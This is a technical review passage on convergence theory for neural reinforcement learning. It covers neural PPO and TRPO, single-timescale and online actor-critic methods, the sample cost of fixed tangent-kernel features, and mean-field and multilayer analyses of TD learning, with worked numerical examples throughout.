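Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used methods in deep reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent collects data with its current policy, then looks for a new policy that scores well on the critic's estimates, with a penalty for moving far from the current one. The earlier trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) uses a hard limit on the move instead of a penalty. In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that a variant of PPO with two wide networks converges to an optimal policy.

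### The ideal update

Let Q_k be the critic's estimate in round k and π_k the current policy. In every state, the variant looks for the action probabilities π that maximise

Σ_a Q_k(s,a) π(a|s) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_k)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger η makes moving cheaper. At the maximum, Q_k(s,a) − (1/η) log(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) has the same value for every action, so

π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) exp(ηQ_k(s,a))

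This is the update that natural policy gradient makes with exact Q-values.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 2, the current policy takes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and η = 1. Multiplying these probabilities by e¹ and e² gives 2.17 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40. The objective is 1.20 if the policy does not change and 1.30 at the new probabilities. Always taking the better action would give 0.39, because the penalty for that change is log 5, about 1.61. With η = 0.1, the better action's probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.22.

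### Fitting the actor by least squares

The formula gives probabilities, but the actor is a network with scores f and a policy proportional to exp(τf). Its new scores should satisfy τ_{k+1}f_{k+1} = τ_k f_k + ηQ_k. Liu and colleagues start from a uniform policy and set τ_k = kη, which makes the target for the new network

(k f_k + Q_k)/(k+1)

If every fit is exact, this is the average of all the critics so far. The actor can therefore stay within distance B of its initial weights while τ grows, as in the neural version of natural policy gradient.

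Stochastic gradient descent fits the actor to this target in T steps. The states come from the current policy's visits, but the actions are drawn uniformly so that the fit is as good for rare actions as for common ones. The regression resembles TD learning with a fixed target, so the critic's linearisation argument also applies and gives a mean-squared error of the same order in T, m and B. Both networks restart from the same random weights in every round, which keeps their features approximately compatible.

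### Mirror descent with errors

Gradient ascent adds the gradient to the current point. Mirror descent first maps the point to other coordinates, adds the gradient there and maps the result back. Here the point is the policy, the other coordinates are log-probabilities, and Q_k takes the place of the gradient. Let D_k again be the divergence from π_k to the optimal policy. Each round satisfies an inequality of the same form as the one for exact Q-values in the previous section, with two more terms for the networks' errors:

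η(1−γ)[J(π*) − J(π_k)] ≤ D_k − D_{k+1} + η²M + τ_{k+1}φ u_k + ηψ v_k

Here u_k and v_k are the root-mean-square errors of the actor's fit and of the critic, φ and ψ are concentrability coefficients, and M bounds how far the scores can move. The formula omits a smaller term in u_k². Summing over K rounds in the same way gives a gap of order 1/√K for the best policy, if the errors are small enough.

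The actor's error is multiplied by τ_{k+1} = (k+1)η and the critic's only by η, because the actor refits the whole sum of score increments in every round, while an error in the critic affects only one increment. By round 100, an error in the actor's fit counts 100 times as much as an equal error in the critic, so the actor needs a wider network.

With exact fits and critics, the best η gives a gap of at most 2√(M log|A|)/((1−γ)√K). For four actions, γ = 0.99 and B = 1, M is at least 2, so this bound takes at least about 110,000 rounds to fall below 1, the largest possible gap in the scaled values. The sharper bound in the previous section, which uses the range of the Q-values directly, falls below 1 after about 7,000 rounds.

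Liu and colleagues require an actor width of order K⁶ and order K³ inner steps per round, but these requirements are too lenient. Their error lemma uses the mean-squared error where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives its square root. Correcting this raises the requirements to K¹² and K⁶. With K of order 1/ε², the corrected algorithm needs about 1/ε¹⁴ samples to reach a gap of ε. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) lists the same count for the theorem.

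The theorem assumes realisability for every policy, as Wang and colleagues do for the natural gradient. It also measures reward from an unusual starting distribution, the optimal policy's long-run state distribution. This simplifies the performance difference lemma but weakens the guarantee. If the optimal policy ends up circling a small region around a goal, a policy that behaves well inside that region but cannot find it from anywhere else would also have a reward gap to the optimal policy close to zero.

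### What people run instead

The original penalty version of PPO uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_k ‖ π). In the two-action example, that version would raise the better action's probability to 0.45 instead of 0.40. More importantly, its solution is not an exponential, so the scores could not be summed from round to round.

Most implementations drop the penalty and instead clip the ratio between new and old probabilities. With the common limit of 20%, the clipped objective in the example stops increasing once the better action's probability reaches 0.36. This threshold doesn't depend on how much better the action is, whereas the exponential update moves the probability further when the difference in value is larger.

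Practical PPO continues from the latest weights and makes a few passes over a modest batch of data, whereas Liu and colleagues restart both networks in every round and train them on a very large number of fresh samples. Practical PPO also usually has no external factor τ, so the weights must grow before the policy can strongly favour one action, and that growth takes them away from the region where the linearisation holds.

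In Liu and colleagues' bound, the best penalty depends on M and on the accumulated errors, which vary between problems. They suggest that this is why practitioners have to tune it. The theorem shows that the idea behind PPO is sound when both subproblems are solved accurately, but it is weak evidence about the clipped algorithm, which solves neither accurately.

### Why separate time scales help

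A double-loop method trains the critic almost to convergence before each policy update. This makes the analysis easier because the critic evaluates a fixed policy and the actor receives nearly correct values. A two-timescale method updates both networks at every step but gives the actor a much smaller step size. Suppose each step removes 10% of the critic's error while the change in policy adds 0.01. The error then settles at 0.1. If the policy changes a tenth as fast, the error settles at 0.01. The classical proofs let the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's go to zero, so the critic's lag vanishes in the limit, but the actor learns slowly.

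Fu, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy*, showed that this separation is not always necessary. Their actor makes the exponential update above, and their critic applies the Bellman operator once per round instead of solving for the new policy's values. Write F_k for the Bellman operator of π_k, so that Q_k = F_k Q_{k−1}. The new policy puts more weight on actions that Q_k rates highly, so F_{k+1}Q_k is at least F_k Q_k everywhere, and

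Q_k − Q_{k+1} ≤ F_k Q_{k−1} − F_k Q_k

The right side is γ times an average of Q_{k−1} − Q_k over next state–action pairs. The largest drop in the critic's estimates therefore shrinks by a factor of γ in every round, however the policy changes.

This limits how far the critic can overestimate the current policy. If the estimates and the scaled rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the overestimate after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.004. Underestimation does less harm, because the policy is then better than the critic's estimate. The distance from Q_k to the optimal Q-function also shrinks by a factor of γ per round, apart from a term that cancels when summed over rounds, as in mirror descent.

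Fu and colleagues obtain an average gap of order 1/√K after K rounds, the same rate as with exact Q-values. But their bound contains the factor 2 log|A|/(1−γ)³, so with four actions and γ = 0.99 it falls below 1 only after about 8 × 10¹² rounds.

For linear features, the result needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, or 1/ε² if every round can reuse the same data set. For deep networks it needs 1/ε¹⁴, and the width condition contains the 42nd power of the depth. "Single timescale" describes only the outer loop, because each application of the Bellman operator takes order K⁶ gradient steps, restarting from the initial weights.

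One assumption, as printed, requires the optimal policy's long-run distribution to cover every state–action pair that any sequence of policies can reach. This can hardly hold, because where one action is strictly best, the optimal policy never takes the others. Requiring the training data to cover those pairs instead would repair the proof, but that is still a strong assumption because the data come from a policy that becomes more deterministic during training.

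### Online actor–critic at infinite width

*Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lam, Sirignano and Wang, 2026; first released in 2024) analyses an algorithm with no inner loop. Each step draws one new transition for each network and updates both networks. The data are correlated, and their distribution changes with the policy. Each network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation, and training updates both layers.

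As the width and the number of steps grow together, the outputs follow a system of differential equations. The critic's equation is a continuous-time version of the first-order formula from the section on Q-learning, but it uses the current policy's Bellman operator and data frequencies that change with the actor. The limiting kernel is positive definite because the state and action sets are finite and no two inputs are proportional. The critic can therefore fit any function, so realisability is not a separate assumption.

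The agent explores by choosing a random action with a probability that falls like t^(−c), while the actor's learning rate falls like t^(−b). If reaching any state from any other takes up to n₀ steps, and each step may need a random action, the rarest state–action pairs are visited with a frequency of order t^(−cn₀). The critic learns the values of these pairs at that rate, so it lags behind the actor by order t^(−(b−cn₀)). Exploration also biases the values by order t^(−c). Lam and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the true Q-function at the slower of these two rates. Exploration must therefore fade more slowly than the actor's learning rate, which keeps the two time scales separate even though both networks update at every step.

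The actor converges only to a stationary point. Earlier results usually bound the smallest gradient during training, but this one also covers the end of training. The speed depends heavily on n₀. When n₀ = 1, the guaranteed rate for the smallest squared gradient can approach T^(−1/2), where T here is the training time, so a tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as long. When n₀ = 10, the exponent is about 0.15 and the same reduction takes about 3 million times as long. A schedule that doesn't require knowing n₀ guarantees a rate of only 1/log T.

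A small gradient also doesn't show that the policy earns a high reward. If one of two actions is better by 1 and the policy takes it with probability p, the gradient with respect to that action's score is p(1−p). At p = 0.001 this is about 0.001, although the policy misses almost all the available reward. Lam and colleagues prove convergence to an optimal policy only under the assumption that the current policy keeps covering the optimal one. They concede that this condition may not be verifiable in practice.

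Softmax policy gradient can be extremely slow even with exact gradients. Ged and Han Veiga (2024), in *Matryoshka Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe a result of Li and co-authors, who constructed environments with three actions per state in which the method needs a number of steps doubly exponential in 1/(1−γ).

Lam and colleagues give no error bound for finite width. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) extends the analysis to other scalings of the output and drops the clipping of the critic's values in the actor's update. The actor again converges to a stationary point.

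### Proofs that do not need the tangent kernel

Linearisation serves only to bound the fitting errors, and the mirror-descent argument does not use it. Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, therefore assume such a bound and allow any parametrised function as the actor. Earlier general methods searched for the best policy among those the network can represent. That set is usually not convex, and without convexity the key inequality of mirror descent fails. Alfano and colleagues instead fit a function to the ideal scores by regression and project the result onto the set of all probability vectors, which is convex.

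Their framework also allows penalties other than the KL divergence. With half the squared distance between probability vectors, the ideal update adds ηQ to the probabilities and projects the result back onto the set of probability vectors. In the two-action example, this moves the probability of the better action from 0.2 to 0.7 when η = 1, and to 1 when η = 2, a value the exponential update never reaches. In tests on CartPole and Acrobot, several such variants were competitive with PPO, and the KL version was not clearly the best.

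If the step size grows geometrically, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of

2(1+ν)√(Cε_fit)/(1−γ)

Here ε_fit bounds the mean-squared regression error in every round, C is a concentrability coefficient, and ν is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state visits to the current policy's. With ν = C = 10 and γ = 0.99, the first part of the bound falls by a factor of about 38,000 in 100 rounds. But lowering the floor to 10, when values reach 100, requires a typical regression error of 0.0014, and the theorem assumes this accuracy without proving that a network can reach it. When Alfano and colleagues apply the theorem to actual networks, they return to sufficiently wide shallow ones and need about 1/ε⁴ samples, for ε above a floor that does not vanish.

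Xu and colleagues replace the assumption about the network's function class with one about the environment. They assume that rewards vary smoothly with the state and that nearby states lead to similar distributions over next states. The Q-function of every policy is then smooth, even if the policy jumps between actions. They also assume that the states lie on a d-dimensional surface inside a space of much higher dimension D. For instance, an Atari image has 100,800 numbers, but a few positions and object types determine most of them.

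With deep convolutional networks, the number of samples is of order 1/ε^(d/α+2), where α between 0 and 1 measures smoothness. For d = 4 and α = 1 this is 1/ε⁶ for any D. The sample counts for tangent-kernel methods appear smaller, but Xu and colleagues point out that their hidden constants can grow exponentially with D. The constant in Xu and colleagues' own bound is also large. In the same example it grows like (1−γ)^(−26), which is 10⁵² at γ = 0.99. Their bound counts samples from the environment, not the gradient steps needed to fit the networks.

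*Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous actions without an actor network. To choose an action, the method starts somewhere in the action space and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the critic's value, with added noise. The critic is a deep sigmoid network. A second network estimates the noise in the Bellman error so that the method can subtract it, which deals with the double-sampling problem without a semi-gradient.

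The proof assumes that the Q-functions are smooth and that the agent can be reset so that the data cover the whole state–action space. Suppose states and actions have six dimensions in total, two of them for actions, and the Q-functions have smoothness index 3 and are strongly concave in the action. The gap then falls like n^(−1/8), where n is the number of samples per round, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many samples. The bound accounts for errors from finite data, sampling and the number of rounds, but not for failure to find the best-fitting critic. A tangent-kernel proof does bound that optimisation error, which is its main advantage over these alternatives.

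Ged and Han Veiga avoid the coupling between rounds by fixing the number of steps in an episode and training a separate policy for each number of steps remaining. Each policy depends only on the policies for later steps. With softmax-linear policies, an entropy bonus and exact gradients, training converges to the best policy in the class even when realisability fails. For neural networks, they prove global convergence only in the linearised regime and give no rate.

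*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also relies on linearisation. It studies agents that maximise long-run average reward under constraints. After T samples, the average gap is of order 1/√T up to logarithms, plus errors from the actor's and critic's function classes. Reducing the 1/√T term to ε takes about 1/ε² samples, far fewer than 1/ε¹⁴, but the critic's error is still that of a linearised network. The proof also requires the eigenvalues of the policy's Fisher matrix to stay well above zero for all weights, a condition that very wide networks usually violate.

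## Networks whose features change during training

The convergence theorems so far apply to networks whose features stay almost fixed during training, which limits what the networks can learn from a realistic amount of data. Theorists have measured this limit in supervised learning, and the results carry over to value functions. If the next state does not depend on the current one, the value of a state is its expected reward plus a constant, so learning the value function includes learning the reward function from examples.

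### What fixed features cost

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied linearised networks whose inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions. When the number of samples is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), a kernel method learns at most the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ to the target. This holds for every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, including the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, but such a kernel needs about d³ samples, or a million when d = 100, to predict it better than a constant would.

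The number comes from a counting argument. Each update of an infinitely wide linearised network adds a multiple of Θ(·,x_i) to its output, where x_i is the training input, so after n updates the network has learned a combination of n such functions. The functions of exactly degree 3 on the sphere fill a space of about d³/6 dimensions, and a kernel that treats all directions alike cannot favour the one the target depends on. On average over random inputs, the share of a degree-3 target's mean square that n updates can capture is therefore at most n divided by the dimension of this space. For d = 100 the dimension is 171,600, so 10,000 samples capture less than 6%. The limit holds wherever the training targets come from, so it also applies to TD learning.

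Even with unlimited samples, a linearised network with a number of neurons well above the input dimension d and well below d² fits only the best quadratic approximation to the target. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to fit the sum of x_i³ − 3x_i over all coordinates with d = 30 and d = 50, and the linearised network did no better than a constant. They also consider a target that is itself the output of one neuron with an unknown weight vector. A network with one neuron represents this target exactly, and gradient descent finds the weights efficiently, but the linearised network's error does not vanish even when its number of neurons grows like a fixed power of d.

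These results assume that the inputs have no structure. Fixed features may do much better if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace. But they still do worse than trained networks on images, which have plenty of structure. In a comparison by Arora and co-authors on the CIFAR-10 image data set, the kernel predictor's test accuracy was more than 20% lower than that of a well-regularised deep network.

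### Finding one unknown direction

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show how training can avoid this cost. One of their targets depends on the input only through z = u·x, where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and x has independent normal components:

f(x) = (z² − 1)/2 + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3)

The two terms of the target function each have mean square 1/2. With fewer than about d² samples, where d is the input dimension, a kernel method returns roughly zero. Between d² and d⁴ samples, it learns the first term and misses the second, so its mean-squared error is 1/2. In 100 dimensions, these thresholds are 10,000 and 100 million samples. A trained network learns the whole function from on the order of d² samples.

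Their algorithm starts with a single large gradient step on the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network. The network's output is zero at the start, so the expected gradient for a neuron with hidden weights w and output weight a is

−2a E[f(x) x 1{w·x > 0}] ≈ −(2a/√(2π)) Hw

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of f. The average second derivative of f with respect to z is 1, because the first term contributes 1 and the second averages to 0. Hence H = uuᵀ and Hw = (u·w)u. Each neuron's gradient points along u or directly away from it.

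The number of samples needed comes from comparing this signal with the noise. For a random unit vector w, the inner product u·w is of order 1/√d, and so is the signal. Averaging n samples of a vector with d components leaves noise of length about √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about d².

Weight decay in this first step exactly cancels the initial weights, so the new hidden weights are a multiple of the gradient. The algorithm then redraws the neurons' constant terms at random and trains only the output layer. Every neuron is now a function of z, up to a small remainder, and fitting a curve in one variable takes few samples. For a polynomial of degree p in r unknown directions, the algorithm needs on the order of d²r + dr^p samples, compared with d^p for a kernel method.

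Damian and colleagues tested this with d = 10 and noisy labels. A network with only 100 neurons reached almost zero excess error, while the tangent kernel and the random-feature model learned only the quadratic term. The learned direction can also be reused for a second target that depends on the same u. The number of samples this takes does not grow with d, because only the output layer needs retraining. This could help actor–critic methods, where the Q-function changes with the policy but may keep depending on the same few directions.

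The method needs the quadratic term, because without it H is zero and the first step contains almost no information about u. For targets without this term, Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for learners that use the labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input, as gradient descent on the squared error does with fresh data. By a heuristic conversion from precision to samples, such learners need at least about d^(p/2) samples. For p = 8 that is d⁴, far more than d² but far less than the d⁸ of a kernel. The algorithm also differs from how people usually train networks, since it takes one step on the hidden layer and then freezes it.

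### The radius that realisability requires

This is consistent with the convergence theorems for neural TD learning, but it means that one of their assumptions is strong, namely that the true Q-function lies close to the functions the linearised network can represent when its weights move a modest distance B.

The tangent kernel of the wide two-layer ReLU network gives a lower bound on the B needed to add a degree-4 function to the network's output. On the sphere, averaging Θ(x,y)f(y) over y multiplies any function f of exactly degree 4 by the same constant, the kernel's eigenvalue, because the kernel is unchanged by rotation. The eigenvalues for a full set of independent functions of all degrees add up to Θ(x,x) = 1/2. In 100 dimensions, about 4.4 million of these functions have degree 4, so their shared eigenvalue is at most 1/(8.8 million). A degree-4 function with mean square 1 has a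 squared norm equal to the inverse of this eigenvalue, so adding it to the output requires B of at least √(8.8 million), or about 3,000.

Cai and colleagues' bound on the squared gap between the network and its linearisation grows like B³/√m. Even with a constant of 1, keeping this bound below the mean square of the function itself requires about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons. A smaller radius B makes the theorem usable again, but training then converges to a function without the degree-4 part, and the error bound multiplies the missing part by up to 2/(1−γ)². The theorems for policy gradient and PPO are more vulnerable to this problem because they assume realisability for the Q-function of every policy.

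### Features from a single temporal-difference step

TD learning has to find useful features from targets that are themselves estimates. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* analyses this problem for a finite-width two-layer ReLU network whose hidden and output weights are trained together, in a family of environments constructed for the analysis.

Each episode has H stages, and the observation x at each stage is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. A few unknown quadratic functions of x, collected in a vector g(x), carry all the relevant information. Rewards are linear in g(x). The probability density of the next observation x′, relative to the uniform distribution, is

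1 + c (T_a g(x))·g′(x′)

where g′ holds the hidden quadratics of the next stage, T_a is an unknown matrix for action a, and c is a small constant. This is a linear Markov decision process whose features the agent does not know, so the expected TD target is always quadratic in x, even when it contains the maximum of a ReLU network over actions.

The main comparison is between two versions of the first informative update, one that changes all the weights and one that changes only the output layer. Both start from the same weights and use the same data, targets and step size. Every gradient is taken at the initial weights, so both versions end with the same output weights, and any difference comes from the hidden layer. Updating all the weights moves the predictions 2(d+1) times as far towards the quadratic part of the target, which is 22 times for d = 10 and 202 times for d = 100. With enough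 samples and neurons, it also gives a strictly lower prediction error.

The factor arises because, for a quadratic target, the hidden weights contribute 2d+1 times as much as the output weights, and the full step adds the two contributions. These contributions are eigenvalues of the hidden layer's tangent kernel and the last-layer kernel, both taken at the initial weights. The network also has the 1/√m scaling, and the theorem requires a width that keeps each neuron's weights near their starting values. A linearised network with all its tangent features would therefore respond just as strongly. The result shows that training the hidden layer is better than freezing it, but not that it is better than using fixed tangent features. A kernel needs only about d² samples to learn quadratics.

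The analysis of later updates is more informative about bootstrapping. It assumes two actions, a = +1 and a = −1, and a reward only at the last stage. In the smallest case, with one hidden quadratic per stage, this reward is 1/2 + a g(x)/16, where g(x) is proportional to (u·x)² − 1 for an unknown direction u. The agent explores at random. Under a random policy, every Q-value before the last stage is exactly 1/2, so evaluating that policy would give the earlier stages nothing to learn from.

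The maximum in the target changes this. Suppose the critic for the last stage has learned c + b a g(x), with b positive but much too small. The better action then has value c + b|g(x)|. Since g takes many slightly negative values and a few large positive ones, |g| is positively correlated with g. The transition density turns that correlation into a term proportional to ab times the hidden quadratic of the previous stage. This term has the right sign for any positive b, so even a rough estimate at one stage identifies the better action one stage earlier. The signal moves back one stage per update while the later stages keep improving. On the order of Hd updates, up to logarithmic factors, are enough.

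An agent that first explores at random and then follows its greedy policy has regret of order d³H^(1/3)T^(2/3) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where regret is the total reward it loses relative to the optimal policy. The network's width has to grow like d⁶(T/H)^(2/3).

The construction is very special, though. In the smallest case, the density of the next observation always lies between 7/8 and 9/8 of the uniform density, so random exploration covers everything and the agent's actions hardly matter. For d = 10, the random policy earns 0.5 per episode and the optimal policy at most about 0.508. The advantage of the better action shrinks by a factor of at least 480 with each stage further from the reward. If every hidden constant and logarithm is 1, the regret bound takes more than 10¹⁵ episodes to fall below the regret of always acting at random.

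### Neurons as a distribution

Features can change substantially in a very wide network under the mean-field scaling, which makes the output an average over the neurons,

Q(x) = (1/m) Σ_i φ(x;θ_i)

where θ_i contains all the weights of neuron i and φ is that neuron's output. With the factor 1/√m, a movement of about 0.01 per neuron was enough at m = 10,000. With the factor 1/m, the same change in the output requires every neuron to move by a distance of order 1 at any width, and a neuron that moves that far computes a different feature. The gradient for each neuron is also smaller by a factor of m, so the step size has to grow in proportion to m.

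The order of the neurons does not affect the average, so the distribution ρ of their weights determines the output:

Q(x;ρ) = ∫ φ(x;θ) ρ(dθ)

The output is linear in ρ even though φ is nonlinear in θ. During training each neuron behaves like a particle with velocity

v(θ;ρ) = E[δ ∇φ(x;θ)]

where δ is the TD error. All the neurons react to the same δ, which in turn depends on all of them through Q. As the width grows and the steps shrink, ρ changes like the density of a fluid that v carries along, ∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρv).

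In regression, this motion is steepest descent on the squared error, which is a convex function of ρ. Proofs for supervised learning use both facts. TD learning has no such objective, so its convergence proofs need other arguments.

### What the mean-field proofs establish

Agazzi and Lu prove that if on-policy TD learning in this regime converges, it converges to the true value function. They assume that a neuron's output is an output weight times a bounded function of the state, that these functions together can approximate any value function, and that the initial distribution covers all possible hidden weights. Initialising the output weights to zero and drawing the hidden weights from a normal distribution satisfies the last condition.

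At a stationary point of training, the output weight of each neuron no longer changes, so the TD error is uncorrelated with the function that the neuron computes. If the neurons cover all hidden weights, the TD error is uncorrelated with every function a neuron could compute. The average TD error is then zero in every state, which is the Bellman equation. Because the training flow is continuous, it cannot open a gap in the coverage in finite time. A separate argument rules out limits that do not satisfy the Bellman equation. Near such a limit, some output weights would keep growing steadily, so the distribution of neurons could not settle there.

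Agazzi and Lu leave open whether training converges when the features change, and attribute the difficulty to the strong nonlinearity of this regime. They describe linearised networks as trading expressiveness for a convergence guarantee.

A year later, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, obtained a rate. They multiply the mean-field network by a factor α, so that α = √m gives the tangent-kernel scaling and a constant α gives the mean-field one. Up to training time t, the smallest mean-squared distance to the projected fixed point is at most

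D/(2(1−γ)t) + C/((1−γ)α)

where D measures how far the initial distribution is from one that represents the solution, and C is a constant that depends on D, the activation and the rewards. The proof carries one-point monotonicity over to distributions. It measures the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square movement of neurons that turns one into the other. The velocity field brings ρ closer to the solution at a rate of at least (1−γ) times the squared error, minus a term of order 1/α that comes from the curvature of φ.

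Once the squared error falls below C/((1−γ)α), the second term can dominate and ρ may move away from the solution again. The proof therefore bounds the lowest error reached during training, but not the final error. The guaranteed error is small only when α is large, and the features then move little, because the distance from the initial distribution to the solution is of order 1/α. At γ = 0.99 with C = D = 1, reducing the second term to 0.01 requires α = 10,000, and the solution then lies within 0.0001 of the initial distribution. Unlike in the tangent-kernel proofs, α can stay fixed as the width grows.

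For a finite network, the bound has an additional error term of order e^(bt)/√m for some constant b. If b = 1, the first term of the bound falls to 0.1 at t = 500, and making the additional error equally small takes more than 10⁴³⁰ neurons. Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to Q-learning under the condition that Cai and colleagues imposed on the data. That condition now has to hold for every pair of functions in the mean-field class, so letting the features change during training does not relax the requirement on coverage.

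### Convergence by noise and weight decay

Settai and colleagues proved in 2026 that the distribution itself converges, not just its best iterate. They change the algorithm by adding weight decay of strength λ and random noise of strength β to each neuron's movement.

If the bootstrapped target is frozen, training is regression with two penalties, one on large weights and one on concentrated distributions. The objective is convex in ρ and has a unique minimum, which the noisy motion approaches exponentially at some rate a. In TD learning, the target changes with ρ, so the minimum moves too. Let L measure how strongly the forces on the neurons depend on the distribution that supplies the targets.

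If a > L, the gap between the current objective and its minimum shrinks like e^(−2(a−L)t). When the target distribution moves, the minimiser moves at most L/a times as far. Repeatedly solving the frozen problem is therefore a contraction with a unique fixed point, and ρ converges to this point like e^(−(a−L)t). The condition a > L has the same form as the one van der Werf and colleagues derived for target networks, where the pull towards a frozen target must exceed the sensitivity to that target. The proof doesn't require on-policy data, so it also covers cases where TD learning with fixed features diverges.

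The fixed point belongs to the penalised problem, so the estimate is biased. If some distribution ρ^π represents the true value function exactly, the mean-squared error on on-policy data is at most

(β/(1−γ)) KL(ρ^π ‖ N(0, β/λ))

where N(0, β/λ) is the normal distribution to which the neurons would settle without any data. It may seem that a small β makes this bound small, but the convergence condition prevents it. With bounded activations, weight decay is the only force that holds back neurons far from the origin, so a cannot exceed λ. For inputs of length 1, Settai and colleagues' formula gives L = γG², where G is the largest gradient a neuron's output can have. The condition a > L therefore requires λ > γG².

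If the neurons' outputs initially cancel, the neurons must move a distance of at least ‖V^π‖/G to produce the value function V^π. The β KL term grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least λ‖V^π‖²/(2G²). The error bound therefore always exceeds γ‖V^π‖²/(2(1−γ)). For every γ above 2/3, this is more than the squared error of estimating zero everywhere, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 50 times as large. A sharper version of the bound subtracts the divergence of the limit itself, which could reduce the bound greatly, but that quantity is unknown before training.

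The bias is also large in a case one can solve by hand. The case has a single state with reward 1, and each neuron outputs its only weight, so the estimate is the average weight w. These neurons are linear and unbounded, unlike those in the theorem, but the same two rates exist, with a = λ and L = γ. The average weight changes at the rate 1 + γw − w − λw and settles at 1/(1−γ+λ). For γ = 0.99 the condition requires λ > 0.99, so the estimate is below 1, while the true value is 100. Without weight decay, TD learning converges to 100.

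The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and weaker regularisation can help in practice. Settai and colleagues evaluated fixed policies on simplified versions of two Atari games. On Asterix, the squared TD error without regularisation first fell and then rose, and weight decay suppressed the rise. On Breakout, plain TD was already stable. The noise made little difference in either game. Settai and colleagues did not estimate a or L, so their experiments do not test the condition. The theory describes expected updates in continuous time at infinite width.

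By the same argument, soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the target with a smooth version, converges exponentially on data from a fixed policy. The error bound for its limit contains the factor 1/((1−γ)√p), where p is the frequency of the rarest state–action pair. The factor is 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001.

### More than one hidden layer

These mean-field proofs for TD learning cover networks with one hidden layer. The scaling does not extend well to deeper networks, because if every layer divides by its width, features and gradients shrink to zero in networks with more than four layers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which avoids this shrinkage. It gives the hidden layers the usual initial scale, makes the output layer smaller,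 and sets each layer's learning rate according to the width.

They prove for supervised learning that under μP the features of different training inputs stay linearly independent even as the features move far from their initial values. If training converges, it therefore reaches a global minimum of the training loss. Like Agazzi and Lu's theorem, this result does not establish that training converges. In their experiments with three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, μP was the only one of four scalings that both changed the features and kept them diverse as the width grew.

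### Training the output layer faster

Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, make no assumption about the network's width or about its weights staying close to their initial values. They give the output layer a larger learning rate than the layers below it, the body. When the body changes slowly, the output layer trains on nearly fixed features and can stay close to its best weights. The body then descends on a reduced objective, the loss that remains after the output layer has adapted.

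If the step sizes fall like k^(−3/5) for the body and k^(−2/5) for the output layer, a squared measure of distance from stationarity falls like k^(−2/5) for the best of the first k iterates. Reducing this measure tenfold takes about 300 times as many updates. The theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the output weights, which a small penalty on those weights ensures in regression and classification.

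Zeng and colleagues also apply this to policy evaluation, using temporal-difference learning with gradient correction. Unlike the semi-gradient update, this method minimises a true objective, the projected Bellman error. Their version projects onto the functions that the output layer can represent, whereas the earlier algorithms of Maei and colleagues project onto the current tangent features. Their version converges to a stationary point at the same rate if the features of the last hidden layer stay linearly independent by a fixed margin throughout training. This condition excludes networks with more neurons in that layer than there are states. Even when it holds, the stationary point may be a poor solution.

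The theory does not cover standard TD learning and Q-learning because they do not minimise a loss. Even so, in deep Q-learning tests on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Q*bert, training the output layer at three to ten times the learning rate of the body worked as well as or better than using either rate throughout. The lower rate alone was too slow, and the higher rate alone made training unstable or led to worse final scores.

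## How close deep reinforcement learning stays to its linearisation

The convergence theorems for linearised networks assume that training leaves the tangent features almost unchanged. Only a few studies have checked this assumption for reinforcement learning agents. Their results suggest that networks of ordinary size leave the linearised regime, although very wide policy networks matched their linearised versions in one robot task.

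### What one can measure

The distance between the current and initial weights corresponds to the radius B in the theorems. This distance alone is a poor measure of how close a network stays to its linearisation, because rescaling the weights changes the distance without changing the function.

The gap between the trained network and its linearisation is more informative. One can measure it by putting the final weights into both Q(x;W) and Q_lin(x;W) and comparing the outputs, or by training a linearised network separately and comparing the rewards the two agents earn. The two tests can give different results, since agents with quite different functions may earn the same reward.

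A third option is to compute the kernel matrix for a fixed set of inputs at the initial weights and again at later weights. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as vectors, is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. The rank of the later matrix, or the number of its eigenvalues above some threshold, shows how many independent patterns of values the network can still learn at a useful speed.

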